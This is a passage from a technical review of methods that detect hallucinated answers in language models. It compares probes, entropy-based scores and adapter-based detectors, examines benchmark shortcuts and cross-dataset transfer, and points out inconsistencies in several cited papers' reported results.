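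MIND took 0.05 seconds to check an answer, while Llama-2-7B-Chat took 1.52 seconds to write one and SelfCheckGPT took about 15 seconds to check it. MIND's training text should come from the model it will monitor. When Su and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states as it processed continuations written by OPT-6.7B, the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.24. Each new model therefore needs new continuations and a new classifier, though no one has to check the answers.

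#### Predicting disagreement

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) combine the idea behind EigenScore with a linear probe. They sample ten answers to each training question and use a second language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. The semantic entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Van Dijk applies the same formula to attention weights.

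Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, ten different ones give 2.30, and seven answers of Paris, two of Rome and one of Naples give 0.80. Kossen and colleagues divide the training questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that keeps the values within each group closest together. They train a logistic regression probe to predict the group from the hidden state of one more answer, the model's most likely one. Once trained, the probe needs only that answer. It can also use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts writing, but it then predicts entropy slightly less accurately.

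Kossen and colleagues tested five models, from Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) to Llama-3-70B. On tasks like those in the training data, the entropy probes and probes trained on correctness labels had average AUROCs within 3 points of each other. On unfamiliar tasks, the entropy probes were ahead by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while a probe trained on correctness may learn clues specific to one dataset, such as which topics the model finds hard. Computing semantic entropy directly from ten new samples was still more accurate than predicting it with a probe.

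Some evidence suggests that the probe tracks uncertainty and not just the type of question. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. The results on the biomedical questions in BioASQ are less convincing. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because only two answers are possible, and Kossen and colleagues think much of the probe's success there comes from recognising them.

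Like EigenScore, the probe also misses errors that the model repeats consistently. Ten answers of "the Detroit Red Wings" have a semantic entropy of zero, so training would lead the probe to score this error as unlikely to be a hallucination.

#### Using another model as the judge

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to label Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about SQuAD v2 passages. For questions the passage can't answer, a program checks whether the model declined to answer. For the others, it checks whether the model's answer contains a reference answer. If not, it compares the two using sentence embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, and accepts the model's answer if the cosine similarity is at least 0.72. Separately, Mistral-7B-Instruct reads the passage, question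 and answer and judges whether the passage supports the answer.

The main probes are trained only on the Mistral model's verdicts. The string and similarity checks depend on reference answers that people wrote for SQuAD, and their results are used mainly for comparison. The Mistral judge doesn't need those answers, but it needs a passage to check against, so the approach could not be applied directly to questions without one.

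Salehmohamed and colleagues trained five probes on about 10,500 answers and tested them on 5,000 others. The best, a small transformer that reads every layer and up to 96 tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.858, an F1 score of 0.66 and an accuracy of 80%. (F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations.) A neural network that averages all layers and tokens reached an AUROC of 0.744. They did not try a linear probe on a single well-chosen token, so the results don't show that a complex probe is necessary. Their design requires about 25 megabytes of hidden states per answer, or about 260 gigabytes for the training set.

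A larger doubt is that no human checked the labels, so a high score may only mean that the probe has learned to imitate a 7B judge, including its mistakes. Similarity to the reference answers scored 0.41 to 0.42 on the same test. Reversing the scores would raise this to at most 0.59, so the references and the test labels seem to agree poorly. This may be partly because unanswerable questions have no reference answer to compare against.

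### A training-free method that uses labels

TruthV works inside the feed-forward networks. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, write each network's output as

*m* = *k*₁*v*₁ + *k*₂*v*₂ + …

The value vectors *v* are fixed columns of the model's weights, and the activations *k* set how much of each vector the network adds for the current token. For a multiple-choice question, TruthV runs the model once for each candidate answer and reads the activations at the last token. Each selected value vector votes for the candidate that activates it most, and TruthV picks the candidate with the most votes. Another version, in which each vector votes for the candidate that activates it least, works about as well.

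TruthV is training-free in that it fits no weights, but it needs correctness labels to choose which vectors vote. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues take 30 questions with known answers, rank every vector by its accuracy on them, and keep the top 0.1%. For TruthfulQA, which has no training set, the 30 questions come from a school science test. They also chose the 0.1% figure by comparing average accuracy across models and datasets, so the evaluation results seem to have influenced this setting.

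Thirty examples are few for choosing value vectors. Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 of them (11,008 in each of its 32 layers), and TruthV keeps about 350. If all 352,000 gave random answers, about 57 would still get at least 25 of 30 two-choice questions right. Voting reduces the effect of these chance successes, but more labels often help. With Llama-3.2-3B on QASC, a set of eight-choice science questions, selecting vectors on the full training set raised accuracy from 50.1% to 71.6%.

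TruthV's accuracy rises with model size. The figures below are averages over ten multiple-choice datasets. NoVo, an earlier method, votes with attention heads selected using the same 30 examples.

| Model | TruthV accuracy | NoVo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 70.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 78.4% | 71.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | 70.2% | 62.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the truthfulness signals in value vectors become more pronounced in larger models. But these figures measure how often the method picks the right option, not how well it separates a model's correct answers from its hallucinations, so they aren't comparable with AUROC. A larger model may simply encode more of the answers, which would help any method that draws on them. NoVo gained slightly more than TruthV in both families, which fits this simpler explanation.

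Part of the signal also comes from wording. When Liu and colleagues replaced every noun with a placeholder, which removed most of the factual content, Gemma-2 2B's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 43.6%, still above the 29.1% expected from random guessing.

TruthV has no general threshold for judging a single answer, because typical activation levels vary from question to question. To test it on hallucination detection, Liu and colleagues added "Yes" and "No" as candidate verdicts after each answer and compared the activations. They again used 30 labelled examples for selection, and average accuracy on the HaluEval benchmark ranged from 66% with Llama-2-7B to 81% with Qwen3-4B.

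### What people still have to supply

The methods differ in how many answers they need in use and in what someone must provide beforehand:

| Method | Model runs per question in use | Correctness labels in the original setup | Other inputs and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Ten sampled answers | Only to set a threshold | Sampling settings; middle layer fixed in advance |
| HaloScope | One answer | 100 per dataset | Pool of unchecked answers |
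| MIND | One answer | None for training | Wikipedia articles; software that finds entities |
| Semantic entropy probe | One answer | None for training | Questions; a model that compares meanings; choice of layers |
| Probe trained on a judge's verdicts | One answer | None from people for training | Passages; a judge model |
| TruthV | One pass per candidate | 30 per dataset | Candidate answers or verdicts; share of vectors to keep |

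Every score in the table except TruthV's vote also needs a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose theirs using labelled answers, balancing the hallucinations caught against the correct answers wrongly flagged.

The same detector may also use correctness labels in one paper and not in another. Li and colleagues train MIND on correctness labels in their benchmark, because its Wikipedia labels are tied to the original setting. Their result for MIND therefore measures a supervised probe and can't show how well the version without correctness labels works.

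## How much accuracy survives controlled tests and new datasets

Most of the AUROC values so far come from the people who designed the detectors and chose the test datasets. Detectors do less well in larger comparisons under shared conditions. Some high scores depend on clues that have little to do with truth, and a detector fitted on one dataset often does little better than chance on another.

### Reading the wording instead of the error

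On a teacher-forced benchmark, the correct and false answers often come from different writers. Suppose people wrote the correct answers as short phrases, such as "in 1889", and a chatbot wrote the false ones as full sentences, such as "The tower opened to visitors in 1901". A program could separate them just by counting words. A probe could also rely on length or style, because hidden states carry information about both. It would then fail on a real chatbot, whose right and wrong answers look alike.

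Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to measure how much of the field's progress this explains. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and four of them on eleven other models, ranging from 3.8B to 72B. They class four of their six datasets as teacher-forced: HaluEval (whose answer pairs come from ChatGPT), MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions. They class the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live-generated.

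As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a text-similarity score computed without the language model. The score is the cosine similarity between weighted word counts of the false answer and the reference answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flag any detector that scores within 0.05 of the control, since it may be using only wording.

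The control has weaknesses too. It needs the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. The published formula also gives only one number per pair of answers, so it could not rank one answer above the other. A high control score therefore suggests a problem with the dataset, but it doesn't prove that a particular detector exploits the wording.

A rerun of HaluEval gives more direct evidence. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe scored 0.96 on the prewritten answers but only 0.62 on live-generated ones, losing about three-quarters of its margin over chance. Part of the drop may have another cause, because a model's own mistakes could be subtler than those ChatGPT invents on request. Either way, the 0.96 is a poor predictor of how the probe would perform in use. The small trial by Lee and colleagues showed a similarly large drop.

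### Twenty-two methods on one 70B model

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call their probe DRIFT, but an unrelated paper by Bhatnagar and colleagues has the same name, so "layer-difference probe" is a safer label. The probe averages the answer tokens' hidden states at each of four depths, takes the difference between every pair of depths, and fits a logistic regression to those differences. Using the averages directly instead of the differences lowered AUROC on HaluBench only from 0.915 to 0.911. This makes sense because a linear probe can form the differences itself: *w* · (*h*₂ − *h*₁) = *w* · *h*₂ − *w* · *h*₁.

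The table gives AUROC for some of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA here is a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, not Azaria and Mitchell's neural network.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Layer-difference probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
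| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |

On HaluBench, the two supervised probes, which are trained on correctness labels, are far ahead of MIND, HaloScope, the semantic entropy probe and EigenScore. The lead extends beyond the 70B model. Averaged over all twelve models, SAPLMA scored 0.88 on HaluBench and 0.71 on TruthfulQA, although the TruthfulQA scores vary with model size. SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers, averaged 0.56 on HaluBench and 0.54 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, both supervised probes came close to their best accuracy with only 250 labelled answers.

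The comparison may be unfair to some of the losing methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they reimplemented MIND with training labels taken from entropy, whereas the original takes them from Wikipedia. They also say they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, for every generation pass. If they did so for the repeated samples too, all ten answers to a question would be identical and EigenScore would have no disagreement to measure. That would explain why it scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets, but not why it scored 0.59 on TruthfulQA.

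### Where the text and tables disagree

Several statements in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's paper conflict with its tables, and some of the conflicts affect the conclusions. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table gives 0.39 for PRISM, another supervised probe, and 0.78 for activation variance. A 20% test split of their 500 RAGTruth answers contains 100. With so few answers, guessing would usually score between about 0.38 and 0.62, so PRISM's score is compatible with chance, but the score for activation variance is not.

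Activation variance measures how much each number in the hidden state varies across ten sampled answers and feeds the variances to a logistic regression. Its 0.78 on RAGTruth, if correct, is by far the best result on that dataset, but its 0.27 on TruthfulQA makes the 0.78 hard to trust. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the low score to models repeating popular myths confidently, which makes false answers vary less than true ones. But a classifier trained on labels from TruthfulQA should have learned this pattern and reversed its scores. The 0.78 needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it or dismisses it.

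They also describe MIND, HaloScope and semantic entropy probes as near chance on HaluBench, with scores of 0.49 to 0.62, but the table gives all three 0.67, which is weak but probably better than guessing. A fairer criticism is that all three scored below the text-similarity control, which scored 0.77.

The control's score is also uncertain, because a diagram in the same paper puts it at about 0.50 on live-generated benchmarks. The higher figure is more likely to be right for HaluBench, since the paper elsewhere reports that the layer-difference probe, which scored 0.915, beat the control by 0.144. That implies a control score of 0.771, which would mean HaluBench contains wording clues of its own. Two other results also suggest this. On HaluBench, accuracy stopped improving after about 20 training examples, and a method that supposedly requires teacher-forced data scored 0.97.

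The last conflict is in a table that shows the layer-difference probe's scores for pairs of training and test datasets. When the probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, its scores should match the main results, but they are much lower: 0.64 instead of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.60 instead of 0.73 on TruthfulQA, and 0.80 instead of 0.91 on HaluBench. The 0.64 is close to the score of 0.62 on live-generated answers, so this table may use different answers from the main results.

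The gap between supervised and label-free methods on HaluBench remains despite these problems, because even the lower score of 0.80 is well above 0.67. The warning about HaluEval also still holds. The evidence on TruthfulQA is weaker. SAPLMA beats the text control by 0.06, just enough to pass Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test, but the layer-difference probe's margin of 0.04 is too small to pass. The claim that internal signals contain almost nothing useful on RAGTruth is too strong, because the 0.78 is unexplained and other experiments with observer models have scored much higher.

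### A shortcut in RAGTruth

RAGTruth has a different problem, which can make a detector look better than it is. It contains 17,790 answers that six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama-2, wrote from supplied sources. The prompts cover three tasks: answering everyday questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. People marked the unsupported parts of each answer. Llama-3.3-70B is not one of the six models, so in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test it was apparently processing answers that other models had written.

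Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that the third task, called data-to-text, produces many more hallucinations than the others. For Llama-2-7B, annotators found them in 86% of data-to-text answers, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the task. Suppose each task supplied 100 answers at these rates. Flagging every data-to-text answer and nothing else would catch 86 of the 184 hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 14 of the 116 correct ones. For a yes-or-no rule like this,

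AUROC = ½ (1 + share of hallucinations caught − share of correct answers flagged) = ½ (1 + 0.47 − 0.12) = 0.67

On the real test set, this rule scored 0.71, even though it does not use the answer. That is close to the published scores on the same data, which were 0.70 for SAPLMA, 0.71 for a semantic entropy probe and 0.73 to 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP. ReDeEP, a formula for answers based on a source, combines a measure of the model's attention to the source with a measure of how much the feed-forward networks change the model's internal representation, on the theory that those networks add remembered facts.

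The task is also easy to read from hidden states. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified the data-to-text prompts perfectly, probably because they contain data in JSON, a format full of brackets and field names. This doesn't prove that every detector relies on the task, but the scores for each task suggest that it matters a great deal:

| Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth | ReDeEP | SAPLMA | Logistic regression |
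|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Question answering | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Summarisation | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| All three together | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Each detector does better on the combined data than on any single task, as expected if it partly sorts answers by task. Within a task, the simple logistic regression beats both published methods, though its score may be slightly inflated because Dubanowska and colleagues picked its best layer after seeing the results. A detector can still do well on a single task. With Mistral-7B, SAPLMA scored 0.89 on question answering alone, where sorting by task can't help.

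This may also explain why SAPLMA scored only 0.46 on RAGTruth in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison. They describe their sample as news and question answering, so they may have left out the data-to-text prompts, which would also remove the shortcut.

### The same recipes on seventeen datasets

In OpenHalDet, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, each model writes its own answers rather than using prewritten ones. GPT-4o-mini compares the answers with references and labels them correct, hallucinated or abstaining. Li and colleagues drop the abstentions and split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They ran all 17 datasets on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

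The table averages their AUROC values over the four models. Self-evaluation means asking the model whether its answer is correct, which needs an extra run but no training.

| Type of task | SAPLMA | Self-evaluation | Perplexity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Answers from retrieved sources (RAGTruth) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
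| Summarisation | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics (2 datasets) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Science theorems | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Writing code (2 datasets) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Calling software tools | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

A supervised probe on a frozen model works to some degree on every type of task, but its accuracy ranges from good on tool calls to poor on summaries. Over all 17 datasets, SAPLMA averages 0.75, self-evaluation 0.70, perplexity 0.68 and EigenScore 0.62. HaloScope averages 0.60, even though Li and colleagues used the training labels to choose its settings. So access to hidden states does not guarantee better detection. On Llama-3.2-3B, the methods that use internal signals averaged 0.659, slightly below those that use token probabilities (0.665) and those that use only text (0.661).

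SAPLMA's RAGTruth scores, from 0.70 to 0.78, are again very different from the 0.46 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study. In OpenHalDet each model judges its own answers, which may raise the scores. But Li and colleagues combine all the tasks into one RAGTruth score per model, so the data-to-text shortcut could account for some of the difference.

Small differences in these results mean little. Qwen3-8B's scores on HotpotQA are all consistent with a test set that has only 64 possible pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, which could be as few as 16 answers. SAPLMA scored 0.95 there, and the supervised version of MIND scored 0.58. HaloScope's scores for the two Llama models are identical to two decimal places (on a scale of 100) on nine of the 17 datasets, which looks like a copying error. No score is below 0.50, although weak detectors on small test sets should sometimes score lower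 than that by chance. If Li and colleagues reversed such scores, the weaker methods look better than they are.

### Moving a fitted detector to another dataset

OpenHalDet trains a new probe for every dataset, so it can't show whether one probe works on several. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this with the layer-difference probe on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probe on each of six datasets and tested it on each of the other five, which gave 30 scores. The average AUROC was 0.50, and 21 of the 30 scores were between 0.45 and 0.55. The highest was 0.73, from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench.

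Some probes did worse than guessing on a new dataset. Those trained on MedHallu, RAGTruth or the legal questions scored 0.31 to 0.35 on HaluBench, so they tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones. These probes did poorly even on their own datasets, so they may have learned little that could carry over. The probe trained on HaluBench is a better test because it scored 0.80 there, but it scored only 0.60 on TruthfulQA, 0.56 on HaluEval and 0.52 on RAGTruth.

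Dubanowska and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller models. They trained detectors on Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth answers and tested them on its answers to SQuAD questions, which also ask for facts from a supplied passage. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.55 and logistic regression 0.51, while a logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.69. The logistic regression figures may exaggerate the loss, because they nearly always equal its average recall over the two classes, as they would if AUROC had been calculated from yes-or-no verdicts. A badly placed threshold could then lower the score even if the signal were still there. This doesn't seem to apply to SAPLMA, which flagged every SQuAD answer and so would have scored exactly 0.50 if its AUROC had been calculated that way.

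Formulas with no trained classifier can have the same problem, because someone still has to choose their settings. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP with Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another set of answers based on sources. It scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly, but 0.50 with the settings that worked best on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using the Dolly settings lowered the score only from 0.75 to 0.72, though RAGTruth's shortcut may have kept that drop small.

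Detectors sometimes transfer between similar datasets. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained small neural networks on token probabilities and summary measures of how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer. They used six models with up to 14B parameters that can answer in Arabic, and had GPT-4o label the answers. Detectors trained on an Arabic translation of TruthfulQA averaged 0.70 on HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions, compared with 0.68 for detectors trained on HalluScore itself. Detectors trained on HalluScore averaged 0.68 on the translated TruthfulQA, compared with 0.75 for detectors trained on that dataset.

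The scores behind these averages vary widely between models. When detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA were tested on HalluScore, the one for Aya-23-8B scored 0.86 and the one for Phi-4-mini 0.72, but the one for ALLaM-7B scored only 0.55. Detectors transferred less well between languages. Those trained on the English TruthfulQA averaged 0.63 on the Arabic version of the same questions, and two of the six scored at or below chance.

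HalluScore is also an unreliable test, because the models got nearly everything wrong. Alansari and colleagues report an F1 score for Phi-4-mini that exactly matches what a detector would get by flagging all 206 test answers if 197 were hallucinated. The AUROC would then depend on how the detector ranks just nine correct answers, so its apparent rise from 0.57 to 0.72 after a transfer could easily be noise. Still, for most of the models, the scores in both transfer directions are too high to support a claim that transfer always fails.

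The successful transfers involve short factual questions in one format, with the same judge labelling both sets. Azaria and Mitchell's tests on unseen topics had a similar advantage because their statements all had much the same form. Changing the form can make a probe fail. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated sentences. Kossen and colleagues' entropy probes lost less accuracy on unfamiliar tasks than probes trained on correctness, but they scored only 0.52 on TruthfulQA in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison.

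Supervised probes therefore work without fine-tuning the model when they are trained and tested on the same dataset, though scores may be only around 0.65 on hard tasks such as summarisation. A trained probe usually fails on a new dataset with different questions, but the same kind of probe usually works again after training on labelled answers from that dataset. Label-free methods are often weak even without a change of dataset. Someone who wants to use a probe on a frozen model should expect to label a few hundred answers to the kinds of questions its users ask, and to test the probe on answers that the model wrote itself.

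## What adapting the model adds to detection

A plain probe uses only the hidden states the model already produces. Several research groups have instead changed the model's computation to make the hidden states of correct and hallucinated answers easier to tell apart. Some add a few trained vectors to the input, some add a single vector to the hidden states partway through the network, and others insert LoRA adapters into many layers. All of these methods leave the original weights unchanged and need some answers labelled correct or hallucinated.

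Detectors that adapt the model also take more time and memory to train. With a frozen model, a developer can fit a probe to saved hidden states in seconds. When training changes the hidden states, the model has to process the examples again at every step. The developer also needs enough memory to compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each trainable number would affect the detector's error.

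### Trained vectors in the input

Mrykhin and Malykh's Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP) insert *M* extra vectors, which don't stand for any word, among the token vectors of the input. A standard linear probe then reads one token's hidden state. Training adjusts the extra vectors and the probe together. For a hidden size of *d*, there are *M* × *d* + *d* + 1 trainable numbers. With five extra vectors in Qwen3 8B, where *d* is 4,096, the total is 24,577, about six times as many as in a plain linear probe.

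Mrykhin and Malykh compared PEP with a plain probe on three sizes of Qwen3. Each model answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA), and a program checked its answers against the reference answers. Both detectors were trained on between 6,473 and 10,000 examples per dataset. The table gives each detector's AUROC and a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

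| Dataset | Model | Plain probe | PEP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.027 (0.020 to 0.034) |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.094 (0.088 to 0.100) |
| TriviaQA | 32B | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.113 (0.106 to 0.121) |
| GSM8K | 0.6B | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.059 (0.040 to 0.077) |
| GSM8K | 8B | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.062 (0.011 to 0.117) |
| GSM8K | 32B | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.079 (0.012 to 0.146) |
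| MedQA | 0.6B | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.005 (−0.037 to 0.048) |
| MedQA | 8B | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.034 (0.002 to 0.065) |
| MedQA | 32B | 0.737 | 0.838 | 0.101 (0.071 to 0.130) |

PEP clearly beats the plain probe in every case except the 0.6B model on MedQA, where both detectors were close to chance. On TriviaQA, the plain probe got slightly worse as the model grew, while PEP got better. This could mean that larger models compute more information about whether an answer is right, but in a form that a weighted sum of one token's numbers can't pick up. The extra vectors would then help by changing the information that reaches that token.

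A weak baseline could also explain part of the gap. The hidden size grows from 1,024 in the 0.6B model to 5,120 in the 32B, so the plain probe had five times as many weights to fit to the same 10,000 examples in the larger model. Lee and colleagues had found that regularisation makes a noticeable difference to linear probes, but Mrykhin and Malykh used one setting throughout. They chose only the layer for the plain probe, while for PEP they also chose how many vectors to insert and where. A plain probe with better regularisation might narrow the gap, particularly at 32B.

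The other datasets give mixed support for the idea that larger models have more to gain. The difference between the two detectors widens with model size on MedQA. On GSM8K it barely changes between 0.6B and 8B, and the intervals for the larger models are too wide to establish a trend, probably because those models made few mistakes and so left few hallucinated answers among the 1,319 test items. Both detectors also got worse on GSM8K as the model grew, so PEP's improvement with size on TriviaQA does not hold for every dataset.

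PEP can also make its prediction before the model answers. When it did, it still beat the plain probe in eight of the nine cases, even though the plain probe could read the finished answer.

The vectors helped much less on unfamiliar data. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. PEP scored 0.625 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.549 for the plain probe, but only 0.527 on MedQA. On GSM8K it did worse than the plain probe, scoring 0.516 compared with 0.568. So the vectors seem to help mainly with the kinds of questions in the training data.

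Training time rose from 85 GPU minutes for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA to about 27 hours for Qwen3 32B on GSM8K, whose answers contain step-by-step working. Using PEP also takes more computation than using a plain probe, which reads hidden states the model has already computed while writing its answer. PEP's vectors change those hidden states, so the model has to process the question and answer a second time with the vectors in place. Adding the vectors during writing would avoid this second pass, but could change the answer.

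### One vector added partway through the network

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, train even fewer numbers. Their Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV) is a single vector *v*, which they add to every token's hidden state at one layer:

*h* ← *h* + λ*v*

They set the strength λ to 5. The layers above then process the altered hidden states, and the detector reads the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Like PEP's vectors, TSV is added only after the model has finished writing, so it doesn't change the answer the user receives. For Llama-3.1-8B, *v* has 4,096 numbers.

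The detector rescales the final hidden state to length 1, giving a vector *r*, and compares it with two reference directions, μ_T for truthful answers and μ_H for hallucinated ones:

*p*(truthful) = exp(κ μ_T · *r*) / [exp(κ μ_T · *r*) + exp(κ μ_H · *r*)]

The constant κ is 10. If *r* has a dot product of 0.6 with the truthful direction and 0.4 with the hallucinated one, the probability that the answer is truthful is 0.88. Training adjusts *v* to make these probabilities match the labels and updates each reference direction as a running average of the answers in its class.

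TSV learns from only 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. After 20 passes through them, it assigns provisional labels to a pool of unchecked answers, using a technique called optimal transport to keep the proportion of hallucinations the same as in the labelled set. The 128 answers it labels most confidently then join the training set for another 20 passes. On TruthfulQA, about 95% of these provisional labels were right. Park and colleagues also used 100 question-answer pairs per dataset to choose settings such as the layer, so the full label count is higher than the training set alone.

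On Llama-3.1-8B, TSV had an AUROC of 0.842 on TruthfulQA and 0.840 on TriviaQA. SAPLMA, trained on labels for the whole pool, scored 0.782 and 0.837. Giving TSV all the labels raised its scores only to 0.855 and 0.872. A TSV trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.798 on TriviaQA, so it transferred much better than PEP, although both datasets consist of short factual questions. Park and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it was similar enough to a reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, TSV's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751.

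Park and colleagues write that their results on larger models improve on those from smaller ones. Their own figures support this in only one of four comparisons:

| Model | TSV, TruthfulQA | SAPLMA, TruthfulQA | TSV, SciQ | SAPLMA, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.782 | 0.858 | 0.773 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.750 | 0.584 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
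| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.836 | 0.831 | 0.897 | 0.838 |

Park and colleagues cite Qwen on SciQ, a set of science questions, where TSV rose from 0.820 to 0.897 with the larger model. But with the larger Llama model, TSV fell by 0.076 on TruthfulQA and by 0.108 on SciQ, so the paper can't be cited as evidence that TSV improves with scale. The drop doesn't prove that TSV is worse suited to large models either. SAPLMA also fell on the 70B model, the test sets have only about 200 to 250 questions, and Park and colleagues chose their training settings on the 8B Llama with TruthfulQA, which may have favoured that model. TSV's lead over SAPLMA doesn't grow steadily with model size, since in the Qwen family it widened on SciQ and nearly disappeared on TruthfulQA.

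Training and testing together took about 0.1 GPU-hours for the 7B and 8B models and 1 GPU-hour for the 70B. Park and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters with the same procedure. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters had 3.4 million trainable parameters, more than TSV, but with only a few dozen labels they scored slightly below it, at 0.836 on TruthfulQA and 0.820 on TriviaQA.

### LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter changes the calculation inside a layer. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*₀, the adapted layer multiplies it by

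*W* = *W*₀ + *s* *B* *A*

where *s* is a fixed scale and training changes only *B* and *A*. These two matrices are long and thin. For a *W*₀ of 4,096 by 4,096 and a thickness, or rank, of 16, they have 131,072 entries between them, compared with 16.8 million in *W*₀. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

Obeso and colleagues give the clearest comparison between adapters and a plain probe, because they trained both on about 25,000 labelled answers. They put the probe 95% of the way up the network and adapters in the layers before it. They tested on LongFact (long factual answers), HealthBench (long medical answers), TriviaQA and MATH. The training data included no HealthBench dialogues or MATH problems.

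| Test set | 8B, linear probe | 8B, with LoRA | 70B, linear probe | 70B, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The adapters raised AUROC every time, usually by only 0.03 to 0.05, so most of the detection ability was already available to a probe on the frozen model. The adapters still helped on LongFact with the 70B model, raising the share of invented items caught at a 10% false-alarm rate from 65% to 72%. On MATH, that share fell from 69% to 65% despite the higher AUROC.

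Adapters raised AUROC less at 70B than at 8B on all four test sets, whereas PEP's vectors appeared to help larger models more on TriviaQA. This is partly because the 70B probe had less room to improve. On LongFact, the adapters removed 28% of the probe's error at 8B and 29% at 70B. If larger models do hold much more information that a plain probe misses, these adapters didn't recover it.

Obeso and colleagues wanted to flag errors while the model was still writing, so their adapters had to be active during writing and could change the answers. To limit this, they trained on a combined loss:

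total loss = (1 − λ) × detection loss + λ × penalty for changing the output

One version of the penalty is ordinary next-word prediction, which discourages the adapters from damaging the model's fluency. The results in the table come from this version, with λ set to 0.01. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and adapted models, which measures the change directly. Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.50 each and the adapted one gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The divergence is

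0.50 ln(0.50/0.55) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.005

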